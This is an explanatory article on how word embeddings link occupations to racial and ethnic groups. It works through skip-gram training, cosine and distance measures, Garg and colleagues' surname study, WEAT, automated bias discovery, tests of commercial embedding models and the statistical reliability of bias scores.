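# Occupational bias against racial and ethnic groups in language models, and the training of race-neutral word embeddings

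## Word vectors and what counts as occupational bias

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict or produce words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. A word embedding is a vector learned from the contexts in which the word appears, and the term can also mean a whole collection of these vectors. Embeddings became widely used after 2013, when the software toolkit word2vec made them quick to train.

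Researchers soon found that the vectors carried social patterns along with meanings. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) found that in an embedding learned from Google News articles, "housekeeper" was among the jobs closest to Hispanic surnames and "professor" among those closest to Asian ones. Such links between jobs and groups of people, whether in a model's vectors or in its output, are usually called occupational bias. Definitions of bias vary, however, and a link that counts as biased under one common standard can be correct under another. Much of the research covers only gender, and its results may not hold for race.

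### How a model learns a vector from neighbouring words

Linguists in the 1950s observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". A reader who sees the word in sentences about sautéing it with garlic, serving it over rice and eating its leaves in salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar sentences.

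The main word2vec algorithm, skip-gram, turns that guess into arithmetic. It starts by giving every word a random vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, and then works through the text with a small window, say two words on either side of a target word. In "tablespoon of apricot jam", with "apricot" as the target, "jam" is a true neighbour. The program also draws random words, such as "Tolstoy" or "matrix", to serve as false neighbours. For each pair it estimates the probability that the candidate really is a neighbour:

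$$P(+\mid w,c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\cdot w}}$$

Here *w* is the target's vector, *c* is the candidate's vector, and *c·w* is their dot product, a number that grows as two vectors of given lengths line up. Training pushes this probability up for true neighbours and down for random words. In practice each step moves the vector for "apricot" slightly towards "jam" and slightly away from "Tolstoy", and the worse the current estimate, the bigger the step. (Skip-gram keeps two vectors per word, one for its role as target and one for its role as neighbour. Users commonly add the two together or discard the second.)

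The program learns what "housekeeper" means only from the words around it. Suppose a news archive often mentions housekeepers near Hispanic surnames. The job title and the surnames then fall inside the same windows, and training pulls their vectors towards each other. A surname and a job title that never share a sentence also end up close together if both keep appearing near "hotel", "cleaning" and "wages", because training draws both towards the vectors of those words.

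Simple counts of word pairs can mislead. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse" because writers leave common assumptions unsaid. The vector for "nurse" still lies closer to female words. This example concerns gender, but the learning procedure is not specific to gender. *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, explains that a vector reflects how people used a word in the training text, and that this use conveys attitudes and opinions as well as meaning.

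### Measuring how close two vectors are

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the vector for "housekeeper" is (4, 3), the vector for Hispanic surnames is (3, 4), and the vector for White surnames is (10, 0).

| Measure | How to compute it | Housekeeper and Hispanic surnames | Housekeeper and White surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
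| Dot product | Multiply matching entries and add | 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 | 4×10 + 3×0 = 40 |
| Cosine similarity | Divide the dot product by both vectors' lengths | 24 / (5×5) = 0.96 | 40 / (5×10) = 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance | Take the straight-line distance between the two points | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 | √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.71 |

A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives 5 for "housekeeper", 5 for the Hispanic surnames and 10 for the White ones. By dot product, the White surnames match "housekeeper" better, but only because their vector is longer. In practice, a vector's length can depend on how frequent the word is. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length because it depends only on the angle between the vectors. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

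Many studies therefore rescale every word vector to length 1 before comparing them. The three vectors above become (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so "housekeeper" is now closer to the Hispanic surnames by all three measures.

To compare a job with a group rather than with a single name, researchers choose a seed list of words that stand for the group, such as surnames, first names or group labels, and average those words' vectors to get a group vector. Garg and colleagues did this for White, Asian and Hispanic Americans. Averaging vectors of length 1 usually gives a vector shorter than 1, and the more the seed words' vectors differ in direction, the shorter the average is. Cosine and distance can then rank groups differently, so the choice between them still matters when scoring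 a job against a group.

The groups are compared with neutral words, whose meaning does not refer to any group. "Flight attendant" is neutral with respect to gender, while "businesswoman" is not. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked out 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries. They treated the rest as neutral, and they call the choice of words subjective. Few English job titles name a racial group, which seems to make neutral titles easier to identify for race, but some titles are linked to a group in other ways. Garg and colleagues left "smith" out of their statistical comparisons because it is also a common surname among White Americans.

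### Static and contextual vectors, and where they are in use

Word2vec produces static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. GloVe, a widely used alternative, also produces static embeddings, but works from counts of which words occur together across a whole collection of text. A static vector blends all of a word's senses, so "conductor" has the same vector whether it refers to someone on a train or someone leading an orchestra. Garg and colleagues excluded that word too. Later language models, beginning in the late 2010s with systems such as BERT, compute contextual representations instead, so the vector for "conductor" changes with the sentence around it, and its closeness to any group may change as well.

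Dwyer and colleagues report that firms still use static embeddings because they are cheaper and easier to deploy than large language models, and a workshop with financial supervisors identified possible uses ranging from customer chatbots to back-office document search. A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence or document as one vector, either by averaging its word vectors or by using a model such as BERT. A search system can store a vector for every document, compute another for the user's query and return the documents with the nearest vectors. Matching a CV to a job advertisement can work the same way. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers using documents found by such a search, so vector similarity affects which text the model receives. The August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* still has one chapter on embeddings and another on retrieval.

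### Stereotyped portrayals and unequal decisions

A link between a job and a group can cause two kinds of harm, which require different evidence. In *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Talat and Blodgett (2025) write that representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of some groups, for instance by stereotyping them or leaving them out. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, as when hiring software rejects an applicant.

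*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the portrayal kind of bias involving ethnicity. Four large language models invented profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, and one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5, made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. A reader who sees thousands of such profiles gets a distorted picture of who does the work, even though no one loses a job when a model invents one.

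The best-known case of unequal decisions involves a CV-screening tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018 after finding it biased against women. According to Dwyer and colleagues, the tool had learned from past CVs that came mostly from men. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe how embeddings could have a similar effect in search. They imagine two students' web pages that are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. If "computer programmer" lies nearer to male names, a search engine that relies on the vectors would rank John's page higher.

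That last example is hypothetical. Talat and Blodgett note that bias measured inside a model often does not correlate with bias measured in the application that uses it, so a skewed vector for "housekeeper" does not show that a hiring system built on it will treat Hispanic applicants differently. Equal decisions do not show that the vectors are unbiased, either. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that race, gender and socioeconomic status shifted several open models' internal representation of how expert a user is, even where tests of the models' behaviour detected no disparity. When they altered these representations directly, the models' behaviour changed, including in a hiring task. These associations can therefore influence a model's behaviour even when ordinary tests do not detect them, though altering them directly does not show how often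 they affect decisions in normal use.

### Equal association or agreement with the workforce

A link is biased if it departs from what it should be. Under the standard of equal association, a neutral job title should be equally close to every group. Bolukbasi and colleagues adopt this standard for gender, and Talat and Blodgett list "no difference in relative similarity" as the ideal result of a well-known test that compares European American and African American names. Race-neutral embeddings are meant to meet the same standard.

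The alternative is to measure bias against the actual workforce. Under this standard, a job should be associated with a group to the extent that the group's members do that job. *Unboxing Occupational Bias* (2024) compares language models' output with US labour statistics, which include ethnicity, and treats a close match as a sign of low bias.

The two standards can require quite different vectors for the same job, as "housekeeper" shows. In van der Linden and colleagues' data, the models' share of Hispanic housekeepers was about 48 percentage points above the official figure, which puts the real share at roughly half, far above the Hispanic share of American workers overall. In the earlier example with invented vectors of length 1, "housekeeper" has a cosine of 0.96 with Hispanic surnames and 0.80 with White ones. If other jobs suggest that a gap of 0.16 is normal for an occupation that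 is half Hispanic, the vector agrees with the workforce but fails equal association. Moving it to (0.89, 0.45) makes its cosine with both groups 0.89, so it passes equal association but no longer reflects who does the work. A vector identical to the Hispanic group vector would have cosines of 1.00 and 0.60 and would fail both standards. The near-uniform profiles from Gemini resemble this last case.

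Judging by other jobs is difficult because a cosine similarity is not a percentage and can't be compared directly with a workforce share. Garg and colleagues instead checked whether similarity and census shares rise together across many occupations, and found that they do, clearly for Hispanic workers and less strongly for Asian workers. But individual jobs can lie well off the trend even when such a correlation holds.

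Racial groups differ much more in size than men and women do. A job that is half women can satisfy both standards at once, but a job whose staff mirrored the whole American workforce would still be mostly White. For race, agreement with the workforce could therefore mean matching a group's raw share of a job, or matching how far that share exceeds the group's share of all workers. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses the relative measure in test questions about which racial and other groups are overrepresented in which occupations.

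Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored ten models against both standards, though for gender only. On US occupations, the larger version of BERT met the equal standard, a split between 45% and 55%, for about 12% of jobs, and agreed with the census for about 49%. RoBERTa scored almost zero on the equal standard and about 43% on agreement with the census. All of RoBERTa's matches were jobs that women dominate, which is the pattern a model would produce if it favored women for every job. A model can therefore get a respectable agreement score with almost no information about the gender makeup of individual occupations.

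Neither standard is right for every purpose. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that treating labour statistics as an ideal can make existing inequities look natural. Equal association also has a drawback, because a system with no information linking groups to professions cannot detect that a group is underrepresented in one. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. More than half did not specify whether the right answer was the world as it is or as it should be. Most tests on word vectors have the same problem unless the researcher names a standard, because they only measure how strongly a job and a group are associated.

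### The objection that society is what needs changing

Bolukbasi and colleagues consider the objection that word vectors only reflect an unequal society, and that the remedy is to change society. They reply that because computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, reducing the bias in them may help in a small way to reduce bias in society, and that machine learning should at the very least not amplify stereotypes by accident. They accept that a biased association could carry useful statistics in some applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

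There is also evidence against the objection's assumption that the vectors mirror society accurately. Garg and colleagues compared the gender lean of job titles in the vectors with workforce shares and with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. Once they accounted for the ratings, workforce shares no longer helped to predict that lean. For gender, then, the embedding matched people's stereotypes more closely than the labour market, so defending the vectors as plain facts about employment looks weak.

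The evidence for racial bias is thinner, since Bolukbasi and colleagues report only one result on race, a comparison of occupations along the line from "minorities" to "whites". "Lawyer", "legislator" and "parliamentarian" were among the jobs nearest the "whites" end, and "butler" and "footballer" were among those nearest the "minorities" end. They did not compare these associations with workforce data, and they left measuring and removing racial bias to future work.

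## How similarity scores link occupations to ethnic groups

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked jobs along a line from "minorities" to "whites", but a ranking based on two words gives little idea of how strong each link is. Other researchers have given each job an occupation-group similarity score, which measures how much closer the occupation word lies to one group's seed words than to another's. In the main study of jobs and ethnicity, Garg and colleagues calculate this score from straight-line distances. Other scores use cosines and come from the Word Embedding Association Test, whose best-known result on race does not involve jobs.

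### Scoring a job against two groups

Garg and colleagues call their score the relative norm difference ("norm" is the mathematical term for a vector's length). With all word vectors rescaled to length 1, they take a job's distance to one group vector and subtract its distance to the other:

$$\text{score}(w)=\lVert w-v_1\rVert-\lVert w-v_2\rVert$$

Here *w* is the job's vector, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two group vectors. A positive score means the job is closer to group 2, and a negative score means it is closer to group 1. Adding up the scores of many jobs gives a single number for the whole list.

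In the previous section's invented example, where all vectors have length 1, "housekeeper" at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.28 from the Hispanic surnames at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.63 from the White surnames at (1, 0). With the White surnames as group 1, its score is 0.63 − 0.28 = 0.35, which means it is closer to the Hispanic surnames.

Both group vectors in that example have length 1. Real averages are shorter, and their length affects the score. If a job vector has length 1 and a group vector *v* has length *L*, then

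$$\lVert w-v\rVert^2=1+L^2-2\,w\cdot v$$

A group whose surnames have very similar vectors gets a long average vector, which increases its distance from every job. If a job has a dot product of 0.1 with each of two group vectors, and their lengths are 0.6 and 0.8, its distances from them are 1.08 and 1.20. The job is therefore 0.12 closer to the shorter vector, even though its dot products are equal. A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a job is equally associated with both groups.

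Garg and colleagues also tried a version that uses dot products instead of distances. The two versions' scores for jobs in the Google News embedding correlated at 0.973 for White and Asian surnames and at 0.998 for male and female words, and they concluded that the choice is unimportant. That seems right for ranking jobs. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so the correlation can't show where zero should be.

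### Comparing three groups at once

To list the jobs most typical of each group, Garg and colleagues subtract a job's distance to that group from its mean distance to the other two:

$$\text{score}_1(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert w-v_2\rVert+\lVert w-v_3\rVert\big)-\lVert w-v_1\rVert$$

In this form, a higher score means the job is closer to group 1. For example, a job could be at (0.8, 0.6), with group A at (1, 0), group B at (0, 1) and group C at (−1, 0).

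| Group | Distance from the job | Mean distance to the other two groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.632 | 1.396 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.894 | 1.265 | 0.37 |
| C | 1.897 | 0.763 | −1.13 |

The job scores as typical of both A and B. B's score is positive because C is so far away that it raises the average. In a direct comparison between A and B, the job is closer to A by 0.26.

Each score equals 1.5 times the amount by which the group is nearer to the occupation than the three groups are on average. The three scores therefore add up to zero, and two of them can easily be positive. Garg and colleagues point out that "mason" ranks high for both Hispanic and White surnames for this reason, and "photographer" is also on both lists. Replacing the third group could change the rankings for the first two, even if their own vectors stayed the same.

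### The jobs nearest to Hispanic, Asian and White surnames

For their ethnic comparison, Garg and colleagues used the ready-made word2vec vectors that Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news. They represented each group by 20 surnames, leaving out Black Americans because their common surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans, and scored a list of 76 single-word occupations. These are the ten highest-scoring words for each group, in order:

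| Surnames | Occupations, from the highest score down |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | housekeeper, mason, artist, janitor, dancer, mechanic, photographer, baker, cashier, driver |
| Asian | professor, official, secretary, conductor, physicist, scientist, chemist, tailor, accountant, engineer |
| White | smith, blacksmith, surveyor, sheriff, weaver, administrator, mason, statistician, clergy, photographer |

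The Asian list includes academic and scientific jobs, which Garg and colleagues read as reflecting the "model minority" stereotype of Asian Americans. The Hispanic list tends towards manual and service jobs, with some artistic ones.

Some rankings may reflect how words are used in the text more than who does the work. The table includes "smith" and "conductor", which Garg and colleagues excluded from their statistical tests. "Mason", "baker" and "weaver" are also surnames, and because the study converted all words to lower case, the surname and the trade share one vector. "Official" and "secretary" might rank high for Asian surnames because a news archive often mentions people called Li, Kim or Singh who hold office in Asia, and their jobs are not evidence about Asian American workers. Garg and colleagues warn against focusing on individual rankings because embeddings are noisy.

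A firmer test is whether the scores follow employment across many jobs. For this, Garg and colleagues went back to the two-group score, with White surnames as the comparison, and set it against the 2010 US census. They described each job's workforce by

$$\frac{p_{\text{minority}}-p_{\text{White}}}{p_{\text{minority}}+p_{\text{White}}}$$

so that a job whose workers are 20% Hispanic and 60% White gets −0.5, or −50%. Sixty-four jobs entered the regressions.

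In their 2017 preprint, Garg and colleagues reported an r-squared of 0.277 for Hispanic workers and 0.069 for Asian workers. R-squared is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. The version published in 2018 gives 0.279 and 0.065, because it uses the percentage differences described above instead of the logarithm of the odds. In both versions, employment accounts for just over a quarter of the variation in the Hispanic scores and very little of the variation in the Asian scores. The Asian result is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.041 in the published version). The corresponding r-squared for women and men was 0.499.

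The Asian result could be weak because the jobs differ too little in their ratio of Asian to White workers. In the published plot, they range from almost no Asian workers to about one for every four White workers, whereas for gender they range from nearly all men to nearly all women. The foreign politicians could be another reason. The choice of embedding may also matter. For gender, r-squared was 0.499 in Google News, but 0.149 in vectors trained on web pages and 0.105 in vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. Garg and colleagues report the census regressions for ethnicity only in Google News.

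The regressions also show that a score of zero means little. On the fitted line, a job with no Asian workers would still score about 0.05 towards Asian surnames. Garg and colleagues link these large offsets to the difference in size between the White population and each minority, and call them difficult to interpret. Group vectors of unequal length could also produce an offset. Because of these offsets, the ranking of jobs is more informative than the sign of any one score.

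### Change over time, and the test that covers only gender

Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine older embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on a collection of American texts and on Google Books. The average job moved closer to Asian surnames, relative to White ones, as the Asian share of the workforce in these jobs grew. The same happened for Hispanic surnames. The average score stayed on the White side in every decade, unlike in Google News.

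This fits the idea that vectors reflect social change, but is weaker evidence than the regressions across jobs. Both lines mostly rise across the nine data points, and any two quantities that grew steadily during the twentieth century would appear to track each other. Asian surnames also became more common in American life, which could have moved them closer to many kinds of words, including jobs.

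When a score differs from the census, the difference might reflect a stereotype or noise. Garg and colleagues could tell these apart only for gender, where they had crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. The vectors and the ratings mostly differed from the census in the same direction, and the two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.81. There is no such result for ethnicity, and noise and double meanings could account for much of the unexplained three quarters of the Hispanic scores.

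The closest test for an ethnic group used adjectives instead of occupations. Surveys of Princeton students in 1933, 1951 and 1969 asked which traits, such as "industrious" or "superstitious", they associated with Chinese people. Their answers predicted how close the adjectives were to Chinese surnames in the embedding for the same period, with an r-squared of 0.146. For 12 adjectives with ratings from both 1933 and 1969, changes in the ratings also predicted changes in the vectors, with an r-squared of 0.472. This is some evidence that vectors pick up ethnic stereotypes, though the second comparison used only 12 words and neither comparison tested occupations.

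### The Word Embedding Association Test

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. If a person sorts faster when female names share a category with family words than when they share one with work words, psychologists take this as a sign that the person associates female names with family. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors instead of reaction times.

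Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) set out the calculation in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*. The researcher chooses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as names from two groups, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as service jobs and academic jobs. Each name *t* gets a score for how much closer it lies to *A* than to *B*:

$$s(t)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(t,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(t,b)$$

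The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the names' scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname*{sd}_{t\in X\cup Y}s(t)}$$

Suppose two Hispanic surnames score 0.20 and 0.10 towards service jobs, and two White surnames score −0.05 and −0.15. The group averages are 0.15 and −0.10, a gap of 0.25. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.135, gives an effect size of about 1.86. By a common convention in psychology, an effect size above 0.8 counts as large.

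That convention can mislead here. With groups of equal size, the effect size can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 whenever all the names within each group have the same score, however small the gap between the groups. If every Hispanic surname scored 0.002 and every White surname 0.001, the effect size would be 2, although the difference would probably be too small to matter in any application. A large effect size means that the two groups' scores overlap little, but the association may still be weak.

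WEAT uses a permutation test to check whether chance could have produced the gap. The researcher pools all the names, splits them again into two groups of the same size, and recalculates the gap. The researcher repeats this for every possible split (12,870 for two groups of eight names) or for a large random sample of splits. The p-value is the share of these splits that produce a larger gap than the real one.

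Garg and colleagues summarise a well-known study in which European American names were more similar to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than African American names were. This result gives a reason to expect trouble when software compares job applicants by their vectors, but it doesn't identify any occupation that the embedding links with Black Americans. The study also found a link with careers, but that result compared male names with female ones.

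WEAT and the relative norm difference are more closely related than they look. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, write the gap in terms of averages of vectors of length 1. Apart from a factor for the number of names, it is

$$(\bar X-\bar Y)\cdot(\bar A-\bar B)$$

The first bracket is the difference between two group vectors. Multiplying it by a single job's vector gives the dot-product version of Garg and colleagues' score. WEAT averages that score over one set of jobs and subtracts its average over another. If one group's names lie closer to all jobs, the effect cancels, so WEAT avoids the problem of deciding which score counts as neutral. But the researcher has to pick a second set of jobs, and the result measures only the contrast between the two sets.

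### Searching for biased groups automatically

Both tests require the researcher to choose the groups in advance. Swinger and colleagues point out that an American researcher, for example, might never think to test for caste and would miss any bias against certain Indian surnames. They wrote an algorithm that finds both the groups and the associations.

The algorithm starts from common first names in US Social Security records, after removing ones like "May" and "Virginia" that usually mean something else. A standard clustering method sorts the names into 12 groups by their vectors, without any information about race. The same method sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, one of which turned out to be mostly occupations. Within each category, the algorithm looks for the three words closest to each group of names relative to the other groups.

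With so many combinations, some associations would look strong by chance. To test for this, Swinger and colleagues randomly rotate all the word vectors but not the names. This preserves the distances between words but removes any real alignment with the names. They repeat this 10,000 times and count how often an equally strong association appears. A further correction keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%.

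They checked only afterwards who has the names in each cluster. The table shows some clusters from the Google News embedding, with their occupation words.

| Names in the cluster | Racial makeup | Share female | Words from the occupation category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miguel, Deisy | 70% Hispanic, 21% White | 56% | translator, interpreter, smuggler |
| Kamal, Nailah | 32% Asian, 56% White | 65% | shopkeeper, villager, cricketer |
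| Dashaun, Jamell | 32% Black, 59% White | 5% | cab driver, jailer, schoolboy |
| Marquisha, Latisha | 48% Black, 47% White | 89% | no significant words |
| Janice, Jeanette | 84% White, 8% Black | 98% | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman |
| Keith, Gabe | 86% White, 6% Black | 4% | pitchman, retired, pundit |

Unlike the surname study, this analysis gives at least a rough result for Black Americans. It is rough because the cluster with "cab driver" and "jailer" is mostly White by these figures and almost entirely male, so it isn't possible to tell whether race or gender links the names with the jobs. Some of the words, such as "villager" and "schoolboy", aren't jobs.

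Swinger and colleagues then asked crowd workers which group of names society would stereotypically connect with each trio of words. They used only the 37% of workers who passed a test on the names. For the strongest tests on the Google News vectors, the workers' most common choice matched the algorithm's 72% of the time. The figure was 80% for fastText, another static embedding, and 48% for GloVe. Since the workers chose among about eight groups on average, guessing would have matched around 12% of the time. The associations therefore resemble stereotypes that Americans recognise. The researchers did not compare them with employment data, so it is unclear whether they also resemble the workforce.

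The search found no cluster of Asian American first names, even when Swinger and colleagues allowed more clusters. It did find one among surnames, including Yu, Feng and Nakamura. The researchers suggest that Asian American naming practices may explain the difference. Finding no bias with such a search is weak evidence that an embedding has none, because a group's names may not have formed a cluster.

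Deleting names from a CV may not help much either. In the Google News vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Listing a college sport could therefore make an applicant's profile more similar to one job or the other, depending on the gender and race of the people who usually play that sport. Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 combinations of this kind, in which two groups of names were each significantly associated with words in two categories. In 99% of them, the words in the two categories were associated with each other as their links to the names predicted.

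### The same test on OpenAI and Google embeddings

All the scores so far come from static embeddings. In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo tested five newer models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Google's text-embedding-004. These models can take a whole passage into account, but the researchers gave them single words.

They used the single-category form of WEAT, which scores one word *w* at a time against two seed lists:

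$$\text{ES}(w)=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname*{sd}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

If *w* is a job title and *A* and *B* are two ethnic groups, this score would be the cosine version of Garg and colleagues' two-group score, except that it is also divided by the standard deviation. Chuthamsatid and colleagues applied it to the 100,000 most frequent words in the GloVe vocabulary.

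| Model | Words closer to the White list than to the Black list | Large effect towards White | Large effect towards Black | Words closer to the White list than to the Asian list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 95,832 | 52,707 | 134 | 51,881 |
| OpenAI | 80,654 | 33,649 | 3,028 | 50,882 |
| Cohere | 85,446 | 36,263 | 1,493 | 48,724 |
| Google | 82,104 | 32,319 | 2,010 | 32,263 |
| Microsoft | 91,012 | 34,996 | 556 | 74,870 |

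In every model, more than 80% of the words lie closer to the White list than to the Black one. The models differ on the White and Asian lists. OpenAI's is almost evenly balanced between them, Google's leans towards the Asian list, and Microsoft's leans towards the White one.

It is hard to know how much of this concerns race, because most entries in the seed lists, which ChatGPT generated, are nationalities. The White list has "American", "British" and "French", and the Black list has "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Kenyan". An ordinary English word might lie closer to "American" than to "Congolese" because English-language text is mostly about America and similar countries. A lean shared by nearly the entire vocabulary also does little to distinguish any particular word. For occupations, the relevant comparison is whether "lawyer" leans further towards the White list than "janitor" does.

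Chance also accounts for some of the large effects. If each list had ten words and all the cosines were drawn at random from a single normal distribution, roughly 7% or 8% of words would reach an effect size of 0.8 in either direction. In the BGE model's comparison of White and Asian lists, under 5% of words reached that size. The gap between White and Black lists in the same model is far larger than chance would produce.

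The results closest to employment involve 622 words related to large technology companies. Of these, 565 were closer to the White list than to the Black list in OpenAI's model, as were 620 in BGE. Four of the five models placed most of the words closer to the Asian list than to the White list. Results for the Black list were similar with 1,120 words related to top universities, but the models disagreed about whether these words were closer to the White or the Asian list. Neither set is a list of job titles. In OpenAI's model, about 81% of all words are closer to the White list than to the Black list, so the 91% for technology words is a smaller departure than it first appears.

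### How reliable the scores are

Every score in this section is an average over a list of words, often a short one. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that averaging hides how much the results vary between individual words. To show this, they simulated a WEAT with two groups of eight names and two sets of eight attributes. They drew all the cosines at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08, so the simulated data contained no bias.

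One of the simulated data sets nevertheless had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. A comparison of the individual cosines, instead of their averages, showed only a small difference between the two groups of names for one set of attributes (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.061) and no significant difference for the other.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add that about 38% of 10,000 such data sets had an effect at least this big. That figure seems too high for the set-up. If sixteen names have independent random scores and fall into two groups of eight, an ordinary t-test calculation gives a less than 1% chance of an effect of 1.27 or more in either direction. The permutation test should also give false positives no more often than its p-values imply, as long as the names are interchangeable.

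Their criticism of the effect size is more convincing. Each name's score is an average over eight attributes per set, and averaging cancels much of the random variation between words. In the simulation, the standard deviation of the names' scores is 0.04, half that of the single cosines. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation doubles the apparent effect. Longer attribute lists would inflate it further, even if the names and attributes were no more strongly related.

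As an alternative, they fit a statistical model to every individual distance. The model estimates an average for each name or group word and another for the whole list, each with a range of plausible values. It also compares stereotype words with two control lists, one of neutral words and one of ordinary words about people, which most earlier studies lack. They applied it to lists for race, gender and religion from a study that had used a different measure, mean average cosine distance, and to Google News, GloVe and Reddit embeddings. The ranges were wide, and differences between stereotype words and controls were mostly small and varied a lot between group words. They conclude that the short lists in common use usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. A few dozen words may be too few to tell, so this doesn't show that the embeddings are unbiased.

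Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak extend the criticism to Garg and colleagues, whose score also uses averages. The position of a single job, such as "mason", could easily be due to the chance inclusion of a few surnames. The regressions are more reliable, because random errors in the scores of 64 jobs would tend to weaken a relationship with the census data and would be unlikely to create one. An unusual surname in a group's list is a more serious problem, because it shifts the group vector and therefore the scores of all the jobs.

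The size of a score also depends on how many dimensions the researcher chooses for the word vectors. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram vectors of different dimensions on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles. They studied only gender, using Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, which averages how closely job titles line up with a direction from male to female words. The measured bias fell towards zero as the number of dimensions rose.

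The lower scores from longer vectors do not show that those vectors are fairer, because cosines between randomly chosen words fell in the same way. Mirzaev and colleagues attribute the decline to geometry. Two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√*n*, which is 0.2 for 25 dimensions and 0.06 for 300. The ranking of the jobs changed less, and was fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards. If the same is true for ethnicity, which they did not test, the top-ten lists from the 300-dimensional Google News vectors are more reliable than the scores used to rank them.

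Scores that divide by a standard deviation, as WEAT does, should depend less on the number of dimensions, because the numerator and denominator shrink together. The relative norm difference has no such division, so comparing its raw values between two embeddings, such as an ordinary one and one trained to be race-neutral, requires both to have the same number of dimensions. Otherwise, part of the apparent improvement may come from the difference in dimensions.

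Mirzaev and colleagues also redrew the gender words and job titles at random to see how far the results depended on them. Vectors trained on Reddit's politics forum had seemed more gender-biased than vectors from its picture forum, but the difference was well within the variation between word lists (p > 0.5). The programming forum remained clearly more biased than the politics forum (p < 0.001). Mirzaev and colleagues recommend that researchers publish this variation along with the score. Garg and colleagues similarly recalculated their results for random subsets of jobs and adjectives and found little change, but they kept the same 20 surnames for each ethnic group.

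## Choosing the words that stand for a racial or ethnic group

"He" and "she" work well as seed words for gender because they differ in little else and occur so often that their vectors are reliable. No pair of English words works as well for race, so researchers use surnames, first names or group labels, all of which convey something besides race.

| Seed words | Examples | What they capture | What else they bring in |
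|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | "garcia", "chen" | Family origin, for groups with distinctive surnames | Famous people, places and trades with the same name |
| First names | "Lakisha", "Emily" | Names that parents in one group choose far more often than other parents | Gender, age and class; rare names have poor vectors or none |
| Group labels | "black", "Asian" | Text that mentions race openly | Colours, regions, and the news topics in which writers mention race |

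### Labels that are also colours

A static embedding has one vector for "black", which blends its use for people with its use for coffee, cars and markets. *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases* examined 11 colour words in GloVe vectors, including "black" and "white", and found that such words are associated with gender and with good or bad feelings. If a job lies close to "black", part of its score may come from the word's use as a colour.

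Researchers who count words in text can use the surrounding words to separate racial uses of "black" and "white" from other uses. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte text collection for training language models, looks at the words that occur near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". *Bias of AI-generated content*, a study of news articles written by language models, treats "black" as racial only if an occupation or a gendered word follows it, so it counts "black teacher" but not "black ball". Neither rule can separate the uses of "black" in a static vector, because training has already merged them.

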